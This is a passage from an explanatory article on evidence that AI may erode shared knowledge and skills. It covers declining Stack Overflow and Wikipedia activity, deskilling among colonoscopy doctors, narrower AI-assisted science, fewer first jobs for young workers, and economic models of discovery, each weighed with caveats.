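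They also ran the same analysis for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. They often found changes as large as those other researchers had blamed on ChatGPT, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This is a good reason to doubt small estimated effects, but it can't explain a fall of 99% on Stack Overflow. The six months also came before most people were using AI. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones, but Ibrahim and Zaki found too few AI-written posts in later samples for that to be likely.

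The evidence that chatbots reduce reading and editing on Wikipedia is mixed. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found a larger fall in views for articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers, and weaker evidence of a fall in editing. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites minor drops in views on some scientific topics and calls the role of language models uncertain. Most readers never edit, so losing them doesn't directly reduce the production of knowledge, but fewer readers could mean fewer new editors. According to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), the effects on editing have so far been muted.

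### Doctors without their AI

AI can also affect what experts can do without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

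Any loss of skill happened quickly. But the study didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they did another 734 examinations with AI. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those, also below the original 28.4%, which suggests that something besides dependence on AI had changed.

Even if the loss of skill is real, it might not harm patients while the AI is working, and randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It could harm patients when the system fails or a clinic doesn't have it. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully is also less likely to notice a kind of growth that the system misses.

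### Narrower research

Researchers who use AI may gain individually while science as a whole explores less. In January 2026 Qianyue Hao and colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, which the researchers measured by placing papers on a mathematical map where similar papers lie close together. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22% less.

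AI is most useful where there is already a lot of data, so it may draw scientists towards established questions. These findings are the clearest evidence so far of a conflict between what benefits individual researchers and what benefits science. They don't prove that AI caused the narrowing, since productive scientists may have adopted AI sooner. The papers go back decades, so most of the AI in them was used for data analysis rather than chatbots. If AI does triple output, science could explore more in total even with a somewhat narrower focus.

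### Fewer first jobs

Young people pick up much of a profession's tacit knowledge through simple tasks, which are often the easiest to give to AI. Enrique Ide showed in a 2025 model that automating these tasks can slow long-term growth because novices no longer learn from experts.

Also in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records for millions of American workers. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the gap. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found that chatbots had almost no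 effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

Neither study measured whether young workers were learning less. If 13% fewer people entered a profession every year, it would eventually have about 13% fewer experts, which is a serious loss but far from a collapse. AI can also pass on skills. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of customer support in which AI suggestions helped the least experienced workers most. A profession would be in more trouble if new entrants stopped doing the difficult parts of the work, and employment figures wouldn't show that.

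### If AI makes the discoveries

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that adds to general knowledge by itself. In the earlier example, keeping precision at 4 takes 1 unit of new learning per generation, whether from people or machines. If people supply only 0.2, AI has to supply 0.8. A steady supply from AI prevents general knowledge from collapsing completely, but more accurate personal advice still reduces the total. That result assumes that AI's rate of discovery stays fixed while its advice improves. AI that improved at both discovery and advice could leave society knowing more even if people learned less.

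AI can already produce new knowledge in mathematics when a computer can check the result. Programming is partly similar, because an AI agent can run a program and see whether it works. An agent can find the cause of an obscure bug without anyone posting a question, but others benefit only if somebody publishes the answer. Anyone, including rival companies, could read the answers on Stack Overflow, whereas an AI company can keep private what it learns from its agents and its users' conversations.

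Medicine depends more on new observations. To find out whether this winter's throat bacteria resist a common antibiotic, somebody has to take swabs from patients. AI could choose whom to test and analyse the samples, and robots could do much of the laboratory work, but patients would still have to agree and somebody would have to pay. A company that paid for the tests and published the results would also help its competitors. The learning externality would then affect companies as well as individual doctors, and public funding would be as useful for AI research as for human research.

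AI could help most by lowering the cost of finding things out. In Le's model, if that cost fell from 30% to 10% of the value of a right answer, the AI system's accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%, and the share of text from people who had found something out for themselves from about 12% to 47%.
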